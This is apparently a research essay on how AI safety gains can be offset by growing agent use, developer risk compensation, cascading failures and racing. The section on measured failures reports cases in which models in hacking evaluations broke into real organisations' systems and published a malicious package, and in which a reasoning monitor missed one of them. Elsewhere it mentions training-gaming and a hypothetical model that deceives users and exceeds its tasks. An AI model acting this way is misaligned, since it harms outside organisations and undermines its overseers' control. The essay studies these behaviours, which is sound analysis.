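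1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−N × p)

where p now counts only catastrophic failures. If p is one in a billion and agents take a billion actions, the chance is 63%. If p falls tenfold while volume grows tenfold, it is still 63%. If volume only triples, it falls to 26%, and if volume doesn't change, to 9.5%.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends only on N × p, so the threshold is again an ε of one. But halving p can reduce that chance by a much smaller proportion than it reduces the expected number of catastrophes. When agents would cause ten catastrophes on average, halving p prevents five of them but lowers the chance of at least one only from 99.995% to 99.3%. When the expected number is 0.1, halving p nearly halves the chance as well.

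To use this formula, someone has to know p. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, a tester would need to see about 3 billion actions without a catastrophe.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues tried to get around this by measuring the probability that each query causes a failure, since a model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still have a small chance of answering it. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely each query was to produce a particular harmful answer. They then used small samples of queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples.

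The method extends a trend in the most dangerous queries to larger samples. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 1 in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The natural logarithms of those chances are −13.8 and −9.2, so the logarithm moves a third closer to zero when the sample grows tenfold. If that continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of a million a chance of about 1 in 15. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest scores on a suitable scale.

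The tests used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

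The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and both samples came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, forecasting the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. One likely cause is a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment but happens to be missing from the smaller test set.

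Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that forecasts about it are accurate. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. The training needs its own safeguards, because an early version without them made the forecast more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from 11% to over 50%.

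Other researchers estimate rare failures directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweights them to estimate how often the original would give them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues break a rare event into a chain of more common ones in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). If a tenth of prompts reach the first level of severity, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, then 1 in 10,000 reach the fourth. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but they warn that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment, because the method generates artificial prompts.

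Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) come closest to real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had an unreleased model write the next reply. After release, they compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the actual rates. Predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the model's training. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the predictions for that model were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same, although they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

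This method suits fairly common failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 3 per 100,000, and a behaviour just below it would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies. Their main tests also left out the coding agent Codex and business customers. They found that changes in what users asked caused less error than differences between the simulation and the real system. That is reassuring for consecutive chat models, but if a safety gain leads companies to give agents new work, the mix of requests could change far more.

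### Damage that grows faster than volume

Twice as many failures can do more than twice the damage. A hospital may be able to correct ten wrong prescriptions a day but not a thousand. If damage grows as volume to the power γ,

H ∝ N^γ × p × s

where s now leaves out the effect of volume on damage. A safety gain then raises expected harm when

γε + τ > 1

When γ is 1, this is the original condition. If γ is 1.5 and s doesn't change, backfire occurs whenever ε is above two-thirds.

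One reason to expect γ above one is that failures can spread between agents. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a fleet in which each agent is connected to c others on average and passes a fault along each connection with probability q. Their product, the branching ratio β, is roughly the number of further agents that each affected agent affects. If β is below one, outbreaks stay small. They average 2 agents when β is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. Above one, an outbreak can reach a fixed share S of the fleet, which solves

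S = 1 − e^(−βS)

When β is 1.5, S is 58%. A fault that starts in a random agent has a 58% chance of causing a large outbreak, and a large outbreak reaches 58% of the fleet, so the fault affects about 34% of the fleet on average. That is 340 agents in a fleet of 1,000 and 3,400 in a fleet of 10,000. The larger fleet also has ten times as many initial faults if each agent does the same amount of work. Harm therefore grows with the square of the fleet's size, at least while outbreaks are rare enough not to overlap, so γ is 2 and a safety gain backfires if ε is above 0.5.

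Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak from one fault to about 6% of the agents. If the groups stay the same size as the fleet grows, γ returns to one. An attacker who starts an outbreak in every group can still reach as many agents as before.

Nagaraj and Lee add that agents can also persuade each other to do harmful things without any technical fault. Under certain conditions the branching ratios of the two routes add up, so two ratios of 0.6 would put the fleet above the threshold even though each is below it alone. All their numbers are illustrative. The sharp threshold also depends on agents being connected at random, whereas real agents may share a few heavily used tools.

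### Shocks common to all agents

Many agents can also fail at the same time without one failure causing another, because they depend on the same model or platform. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

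Nagaraj and Lee prove that such shocks don't average out as the number of agents grows. In their model, each agent's loss is the sum of its own independent failures and a shock that hits all agents at once. For a very large fleet, the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of years is

(shock probability × shock damage) / 0.01 + average loss from independent failures

as long as the shock probability is at most 1%.

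Suppose independent failures cost $10 per agent per year, and each year has a 0.5% chance of a shared fault that costs another $1,000 per agent. The expected loss is $15 per agent per year. In the worst 1% of years, the average loss is $510 per agent, because half of those years include the shared fault. For a million agents, these losses are $15 million and $510 million. Without the shared fault, a large enough fleet would lose close to $10 per agent even in a bad year.

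The theorem concerns bad years and doesn't change the formula for expected harm, but it means that a safety gain can lower average harm while making the worst years worse. Suppose engineers cut independent failures tenfold without affecting the shared fault, and companies respond by running twice as many agents. Expected losses fall from $15 million to $12 million. Losses in the worst 1% of years rise from $510 million to about $1 billion, because the shared fault is as likely as before and now hits 2 million agents. Someone following the yearly figures would probably see only the improvement, since the shared fault occurs once in 200 years on average.

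Trout and colleagues mention several things that reduce this risk. Developers offer model families with different weaknesses, most companies that build applications keep a backup from another supplier, and frequent updates remove old flaws. No shared failure has caused catastrophic losses so far. But backups mainly help when a model stops working. If a model keeps running but sends money to the wrong accounts, the company gets no signal to switch.

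Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is irreversible, detecting a failure afterwards can't lower this floor, and only preventing the action or reducing the share of agents exposed to the common shock can. This follows from their assumption that controls act too late, and they acknowledge that the result weakens if reviewers can block some of the actions. For example, a person who must approve each payment before it is sent can stop a bad one.

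Using different models reduces the exposure but may not be enough. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents running entirely different models can face a common risk if they copy each other more under stress. In their simplest version, each agent passes on a share λ of the average harm among its peers, which multiplies the fleet's average by 1/(1 − λ). If λ rises from 0.2 in normal times to 0.8 in a crisis, the multiplier goes from 1.25 to 5.

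## Risk compensation by AI developers

Developers, like the companies that use agents, may respond to a safety gain by taking more risk. A developer that finds a way to halve its model's failure rate may release a more capable model than it otherwise would have, or connect the model to more tools. If the more ambitious model would have failed 1.5 times as often without the new method, the failure rate falls by a quarter instead of a half. Economists use the term risk compensation for cases where people take more risk because an activity has become safer. Here it raises the failure rate p itself, before anyone has decided how much to use the agent.

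### Drivers in safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without them. Peltzman (1975) argued in *The effects of automobile safety regulation* that the rules had virtually no net benefit, because motorists would have bought some of these features without a law and drove differently once they had them. The rules seemed to have saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

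Other researchers mostly found smaller offsets than Peltzman did. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several studies had found large reductions in occupant deaths, while Peltzman relied on trends in published fatality figures. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset, which suggests the original result depended heavily on the data.

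Motor racing offers a cleaner test because the cars are similar, the safety equipment is compulsory and the drivers are all highly skilled. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*. Their main estimate, quoted in Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), is that a 10% improvement in car safety leads to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means a 10% lower chance of injury per crash and 2% more crashes, injuries fall by 8.2%, so the extra crashes offset 18% of the expected reduction. The headline of Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) is therefore misleading. Sobel expected more accidents but fewer injuries, and called this "a win-win situation" because fans enjoy crashes.

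Later racing studies also found risk compensation. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2014) estimates that three NASCAR safety changes together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%. The largest offset was in Formula One, where safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, according to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior*.

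Researchers disagree about ordinary cars partly because they use different methods. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compares studies of seat belts. Those that use crash tests or police accident reports find that belts reduce deaths by 40–60%, while those that use statewide death rates find about 10%. Accident reports leave out everyone who didn't crash, so they can't show whether people with belts crash more often. The gap reflects more than risk compensation, because careful drivers are also more likely to wear belts, which makes belts look more effective than they are.

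Maheshri and Winston support the lower figure by noting that American belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023 while road deaths fell by only about 2%. If belts cut a wearer's risk by 45%, the figure from crash tests, and nothing else had changed, deaths should have fallen by about 14%. This is weak evidence of reckless driving, because Americans also drove more miles in 2023 than in 2000.

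Compensation can also take years to appear. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that drivers need time to notice that their cars have become safer, and that speed limits and habits adjust slowly. He also repeats a famous thought experiment in which steering wheels have metal spikes pointing at the driver's chest. People would obviously drive more carefully, so the effect can't be zero everywhere, even if many studies fail to find it. Drivers in Sweden faced a milder danger in 1967, when the country switched from driving on the left to the right. According to *Building Speed*, car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, while deaths took two years to return to their earlier level.

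Overall, this evidence suggests that risk compensation usually offsets part of a safety gain and occasionally offsets all of it. AI developers could respond more strongly than drivers, since the risks they take fall mostly on other people, while a reckless driver also risks their own life.

### Trammell's model of one developer

Trammell works out how a single developer would respond to safety work if it weighed the risks rationally. The system it deploys either causes a catastrophe straight away or is safe. C measures how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it, and S is the amount of safety work that outsiders have already done. The probability of survival is

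survival = exp(−C/S)

The developer's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. Trammell measures C in units of value to the developer, so each extra unit adds the same amount to the payoff. The constant k is how much better the developer finds life without the system than a catastrophe. (C = 0 need not mean having no AI, only stopping at the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe.) The developer chooses C to maximise

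expected payoff = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

One more unit of C raises the payoff after survival by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, so

C = S − k

survival = exp(−(1 − k/S))

If S is less than k, the developer deploys nothing risky. In the table, k is 10, and the last two columns add a ceiling of 30 on useful capability, which is discussed below.

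| Safety work S | C, no ceiling | Survival | C, ceiling of 30 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 41% | 30 | 74% |
| 400 | 390 | 38% | 30 | 93% |

Without a ceiling, every increase in S above 10 makes a catastrophe more likely. If the developer kept C at 10 when S doubled from 20 to 40, the chance of survival would rise from 61% to 78%. Instead, the developer triples C and the chance of survival falls to 47%, a rebound of 178% in the chance of catastrophe. As safety work continues, the chance of survival falls toward 1/e, or about 37%.

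The developer is acting in its own interest, since its expected payoff rises from 12.1 to 18.9 when S doubles, compared with 10 if it deploys nothing risky. But people who would gain less from the system and suffer just as much in a catastrophe could easily be worse off.

The result depends on k. When S doubles, the proportional loss from another unit of C halves, so the developer increases C until C + k has doubled. If k is zero, C itself doubles, which exactly offsets the safety gain. C/S stays at 1, and survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, C must more than double, so survival falls. Survival rises with S only if k is negative, which would mean that the developer prefers a catastrophe to life without the system.

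C/S corresponds to N × p in the earlier formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe. The threshold is therefore the same: safety work backfires if a 1% increase in S raises C by more than 1%. In this model the elasticity is

S / (S − k)

which is above one whenever k is positive and the developer deploys at all. At S = 20 in the table it is 2.

Trammell compares safety work to a better method of growing carrots. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes will buy more carrots and may buy fewer potatoes. Carrots stand for capability and potatoes for the chance of survival. Doubling S lets the developer have twice the capability at the same chance of survival. Like the shopper, the developer will choose more capability and may accept a lower chance of survival.

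The exact formula for survival matters less than one might expect. In reply to a comment, Trammell tries 1 − C²/S instead. When k is zero, survival is 67% at every level of S, and when k is above zero, it falls from nearly 100% towards 67% as S rises. Both formulas assume that safety work helps at every level of capability. If it made a modest system much safer but did nothing for a more powerful one, the developer would have a reason to stay with the modest system.

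Developers may also misjudge the risk. Suppose a developer always believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have, and so chooses C = 2S − k. In the example, survival is then 22% instead of 61% at S = 20, and 17% instead of 47% at S = 40. Safety work backfires as before, but survival starts lower. If the developer overestimates how much each addition to S helps, it compensates more, and safety work can backfire even when k is zero.

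### A ceiling on useful capability

The model's strongest assumption is that the developer can always gain more by raising C. If useful capability has a ceiling, the developer eventually reaches it and stops raising C in response to further safety gains. With a ceiling of 30, survival falls to a minimum of 47% when S is 40, rises to 61% when S is 60, and keeps rising after that.

Trammell thinks aircraft followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly lowered the risk per flight, because airlines had little to gain from recklessness; passengers might get a slightly cheaper ticket and no safety video. Trammell acknowledges that a hard ceiling is an exaggeration, since safer planes probably still make pilots a little more careless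 or lead people to fly a little more.

Trammell suggests that people use heroin much less than alcohol, despite apparently enjoying it more, because it is so dangerous. If someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, it might eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and cause more deaths than alcohol does.

By the same logic, compensation should be larger in motor racing than in ordinary driving, because a little more speed can win a race. But the NASCAR estimate is an offset of about 20%, while the model without a ceiling implies at least 100% for anyone who prefers to survive. Racing drivers may be closer to their ceiling than Trammell supposes, or they may not respond to risk as the model assumes. Trammell also expects compensation to be partial in most cases, and doesn't claim to know whether it is large for AI.

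### Are developers holding back?

A commenter on Trammell's post objects that AI developers show no "meaningful restraint". If they already build and deploy as much as they can, C is at its maximum and safety work simply makes the world safer. Developers may continue this way until they either succeed or cause a disaster.

Trammell largely agrees about the present but expects the situation to change. Developers have little reason to hold back systems that are neither very capable nor very dangerous. If a future system could bring about something close to utopia but also carried a large risk of catastrophe, a developer might keep C far below the ceiling, and safety work would then weaken an important restraint.

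The commenter accepts that this could happen, but adds that much technical safety work also shows people how large the risks are. This should make it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer presses ahead while the others wait. This is a good point, because S lumps together tests that reveal unexpected dangers, which give a developer a reason to hold back, and new safeguards, which give it a reason to go further.

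If compensation is a concern, Trammell suggests that safety researchers concentrate, other things equal, on systems of medium capability that developers will deploy anyway, and on areas where developers will be slow to respond. Even if developers eventually offset a safety gain completely, a gain that takes effect two years before they respond provides two safer years. There are also reasons to work on the most capable systems instead, for instance that fewer people are doing so.

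### Competing companies

Competition can remove a safety gain even when no developer would have given it up alone. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), built with the organisation Modeling Cooperation, lets users explore this effect. In the underlying model, companies choose between safer systems and better-performing ones. A safety breakthrough lets every company either make its system safer at the same performance or improve performance at the same risk. A company that keeps the extra safety may lose to a rival that improves performance instead, and this pressure can eliminate the whole safety gain.

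The model has its own ceiling, a performance boundary beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Companies at the boundary can't turn a safety gain into performance, so the gain always reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation therefore concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. When companies are somewhat careful, small safety gains may just encourage them to take more risk, and total safety starts to rise only once safety is cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. The model doesn't account for safety research moving the boundary itself, which would bring back some risk compensation.

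In some versions of the model, compensation is more than complete, so a safety breakthrough leaves total risk higher than before. The paper that presents the model calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires a safety improvement that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the competition, and the paper treats both assumptions as restrictive. Trammell thinks we should typically expect more than complete compensation if k is positive and developers are far below the ceiling. But Trammell's main formula also assumes an improvement that scales to every level of capability, and much present safety work probably doesn't. A filter that stops today's agents from leaking passwords may be useless against a far more capable agent that is trying to leak them. The case for more than complete compensation is therefore stronger for general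 methods of making models trustworthy than for narrow safeguards.

Cheaper computing can make a race more dangerous without any safety breakthrough. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. If all of it grows by a factor of c, the odds that a developer avoids disaster change by a factor of

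c^(α − θβ)

where α and β are the elasticities of safety and performance with respect to computing, and θ measures how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe. Let α and β both be 0.5 and let the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If computing doubles and θ is 2, the chance falls to 86%. If θ is 0.5, it rises to 91%. For identical competitors who choose their spending strategically, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing lowers safety exactly when θ is above α/β, which is 1 in this example.

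They also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer pushes the chance of disaster towards zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it is free to be careful. But a subsidy to a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. In Trammell's terms, a small gain in capability is then worth a lot, which keeps the ceiling far away.

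### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology such as an AI weapon. Each state learns more over time. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. If a disaster occurs, both states lose 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them.

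One example sets enmity at 0.3 and the risk from the weaker version at 5% per attempt. The outcome depends on the risk from the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if they draw level.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version while it is ahead, and both choose the most powerful version if they draw level.
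- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.

These are the safest outcomes in which neither state would gain by changing its strategy alone. Research that lowers the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% makes both states willing to use it, which makes a disaster more likely over the whole race. Below 17%, both states already use that version, so every further safety gain reduces the total risk.

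Greater enmity raises these thresholds. Bitter rivals deploy their most powerful technology even when it is very risky, so safety research starts to help them sooner. But in the model, greater enmity never lowers the overall risk and often raises it. A state that is behind but still has a chance of winning can be especially dangerous, since it may gamble on a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it may become more cautious.

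Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings can substantially reduce the risk, or work on a weaker version of the technology that states could use instead. One of their examples is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to deploy these weapons while substantial risks remain.

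The exact thresholds result from the chosen numbers and from modelling only three levels of knowledge, and the jumps would probably be smoother in reality. The general pattern is more robust, since it also holds with more competitors or when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. But it applies only to states that are holding back. RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled the race to artificial general intelligence, and its results suggest that states' incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

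### When the trade-off exists

All these models assume that whoever deploys the technology trades safety against performance based on their own, possibly mistaken, view of the risk. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this is true of AI developers. It comes from Redwood Research, which studies how to reduce risks from misaligned AI and often uses a model of the same kind. In that model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and picks the measures that add the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost.

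This describes a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because it fears what a competitor a year behind would do. It can also describe a developer that cares less about safety but makes a fixed amount of concessions to its worried employees. If those employees choose the safety measures, they will choose the ones that reduce risk most within that limit.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the developer's. A developer that wants to calm poorly informed staff, satisfy an outside assessor or comply with a law will choose whatever does that with the fewest resources. Redwood Research thinks such cases are plausibly more important than simple compromises over safety. How easily outsiders can understand and check a measure may then matter more than how well it works.

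If outsiders decide what a developer may release and don't notice a real safety improvement, the developer gets no extra freedom from it, so the improvement reduces risk in full. If they are impressed by a measure that does nothing, the developer can release a more dangerous system with no safety gain to offset the added risk. The second case wouldn't count as rebound in any of the models above, because S never rose, but it could do more harm than rebound does.

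Redwood Research also gives a reason why a developer might do the opposite of risk compensation and spend more on safety as it becomes more capable. Once it has a comfortable lead, it gains less from each further advance. This effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to competitors through products, new employees and conversations at parties.

If a company always releases the most capable system whose risk of catastrophe is no more than 1%, C/S in Trammell's formula stays at about 0.01. Doubling S then doubles C and leaves the risk at 1%. This fixed release standard guarantees a 100% offset, as happens when users lengthen an agent's tasks until its success rate falls to the level they will accept.

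### What a release decision can reveal

A hypothetical developer plans to release a new model in October. In September the model falls short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It deceives users more than its predecessor did and often goes beyond its authorised tasks. The developer shelves it and releases a better-behaved model in November.

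This developer does hold back, and it would presumably have released the first model if safety work had allowed that model to pass. But the restraint is modest. Customers wait a few weeks longer for a new model, whereas Trammell's largest effects require a developer to stay far below the capability it would choose if it had no safety concerns. The motive is also uncertain. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so the developer has commercial reasons to shelve it even without considering catastrophe.

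Another developer might give up some capability instead of delaying. Suppose its old model scored 30% on a hacking test and its new one would score 90%, but removing material about cyberattacks from the new model's training lowers that to 80%. The developer has given up a sixth of the improvement, so on this one ability it is much closer to the ceiling than to full restraint.

Outsiders couldn't tell from either decision how the developer responds to a safety gain, because they wouldn't know what it would have released if safety had been easier or harder to achieve. A developer may also change its release standard over time. If it tightens the standard as its methods improve, some of the gain will lower the risk to the public. If it keeps the standard fixed, better methods will mainly bring more capable models to market sooner.

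## What has been measured for AI agents

Nobody has measured ε or τ for AI agents. Researchers know a little about how often agents fail and more about how much work they could be doing.

### Volume

Li used chip sales and an index of how well each chip runs AI models to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). If the number of actions grew as fast, p × s had to fall by 78% to keep harm level (1 − 1/4.6 ≈ 0.78). Epoch AI, which published Li's estimate, reports in *Data Insights* that raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. It built the index because a better chip can improve how well models run by much more than its raw speed suggests, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*.

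Capacity limits how much agents can do, but they may do less. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. If only a fifth of that hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. If recent growth continues, the leading developers' annual revenue will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows much faster or prices fall, many of those agents will go unused.

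Epoch AI has also described the opposite outcome, in which a shortage of computing raises the price of the best models and pushes everyday users towards smaller ones. Volume would then grow only as fast as computing capacity, and a safety gain would mostly raise prices rather than use. An ε measured during the shortage would be too low for the years after it. If the smaller models are less reliable, the average failure rate could also rise without any model getting worse.

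Stein measured how often developers download the software packages that give agents their tools, which is closer to measuring use. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

| Measure | Growth | Fall in p × s needed to keep harm level |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing capacity, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 62% |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 78% |
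| Downloads of agent tools, 13 months to February 2026 | about 175-fold | 99.4% |

The last row almost certainly overstates the growth in actions. The technical standard behind these packages appeared only in November 2024, so downloads started near zero. Downloads also count installations rather than calls, and one installation might lead to any number of calls. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect developers' experiments. Capacity is the better guide, although actions could grow more slowly than capacity if agents do more computing per action.

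The mix of actions has probably changed too. As the first section described, usage has shifted towards tools that change things, and their share has risen about 1.9-fold per year. If only these tools can do harm, and calls shifted in the same way as downloads, then with 4.6 times as many actions in total, the number of potentially harmful actions would grow almost ninefold in a year. The average harm per potentially harmful action would have to fall by 89% to keep H constant.

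### Failure rates

To estimate a failure rate, we need to know the number of failures and the number of chances to fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives both. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests their hacking abilities by asking them to break into fictional companies' systems. It told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some tests connected. In July 2026 it reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

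The three incidents amount to one per 47,000 runs, but a count this small is strongly affected by chance. If incidents occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77. This corresponds to a rate between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000 runs, a 14-fold range.

The three incidents involved six runs. Counting each run separately gives a rate of 1 in 23,500 but makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Four of the six runs were repeats of one test, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. Because those four had the same cause, they provide little more evidence about the overall rate than one run would.

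The choice of denominator affects the rate even more. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts its first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is 1 in 120 million, about 2,600 times lower than the rate from the first search. Most of the added transcripts came from other kinds of work, such as training exercises and tests unrelated to hacking, so the lower rate is a poor estimate for hacking tests, as is the higher rate for everything else.

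Neither figure is a failure rate for agents in ordinary use, because the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. A run is also much longer than a single action, since the runs with incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Stress tests have a different problem. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time across a set of similar tests. These rates are enormous because the researchers designed the situations to provoke the behaviour. In deployment, each kind of dangerous situation contributes

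failure rate = how often the situation arises × chance of failure when it does

A stress test measures only how often an agent fails in a given situation, but the failure rate in deployment also depends on how often that situation arises. If it arose once in a million actions, an 80% chance of failure would add 0.8 failures per million actions.

The comparison between models could still be useful. If the first factor stayed the same, a drop from 80% to 30% would make agents 2.7 times as reliable in these situations, however rare they are. Volume could then grow 2.7-fold before this kind of harm rose above its earlier level. If volume grew 4.6-fold, harm would be 1.7 times as high as before.

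There are good reasons to doubt that the full improvement would carry over. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an apparent outlier for recklessness, so almost any successor would have looked better. In the simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do if they mistook real surroundings for a simulation. Companies that trust newer models with broader tasks may also put them in such situations more often.

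Stress tests also cover only situations somebody has thought of. Anthropic didn't anticipate these incidents in its pre-release checks, partly because it had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved, a researcher needs to observe about 49 failures before the change and 24 or 25 after it, in equally large samples. If the initial rate is 1 incident per 47,000 runs, that means about 2.3 million runs of each model.

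### Severity and checking

Anthropic's incidents also show how much an incident's severity depends on luck. In one, the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. In a third, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the company as real. When researchers re-ran that model from different points in the transcript, it usually kept going. Averaging the damage from the incidents that happened would miss this, so running the same situation many times gives a better estimate of severity.

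We know equally little about how many failures safeguards would stop. Anthropic tested its safeguards on the three incidents from July. The filters that look for hacking in a public model would have blocked all three, and the system that approves an agent's actions in place of the user would have blocked two. Two out of three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. A separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the malicious package because it relied on Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real. This is worrying because the same mistake caused both the incident and the monitor's failure to catch it.

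Stein cites a survey in which 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. The benchmark tasks in the first section took 14 to 18 tool calls, so under such a limit a person would intervene at least once in each. If these companies behave like the one in the earlier example, most of the jump in severity from giving up review has yet to happen. The survey can't show what would make them give it up, because that would require asking the same companies again later and recording how reliable their agents had become.

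Stein also looked at the stakes of agents' work and found that most tools that change things serve medium-stakes occupations, such as computer administration. Finance was the main exception. The number of software packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months, but the total number of public tools grew just as fast, about 36-fold. In other high-stakes fields, tools mostly handled the less dangerous parts of the job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. This evidence counts slightly against a large τ so far, although companies' private tools could be quite different.

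Published price elasticities for AI can show how much use increases when the price falls, but not how much a safety gain lowers the full cost of an action or whether users notice the gain.

### Incident counts

Another approach is to skip the separate terms and count the harm itself. Several organisations keep databases of reported AI incidents, and it's tempting to read a rising count as rising harm. But

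reported incidents = actual incidents × share that somebody notices and reports

If reports double while the share that people report goes from 5% to 15%, the actual number of incidents has fallen by a third.

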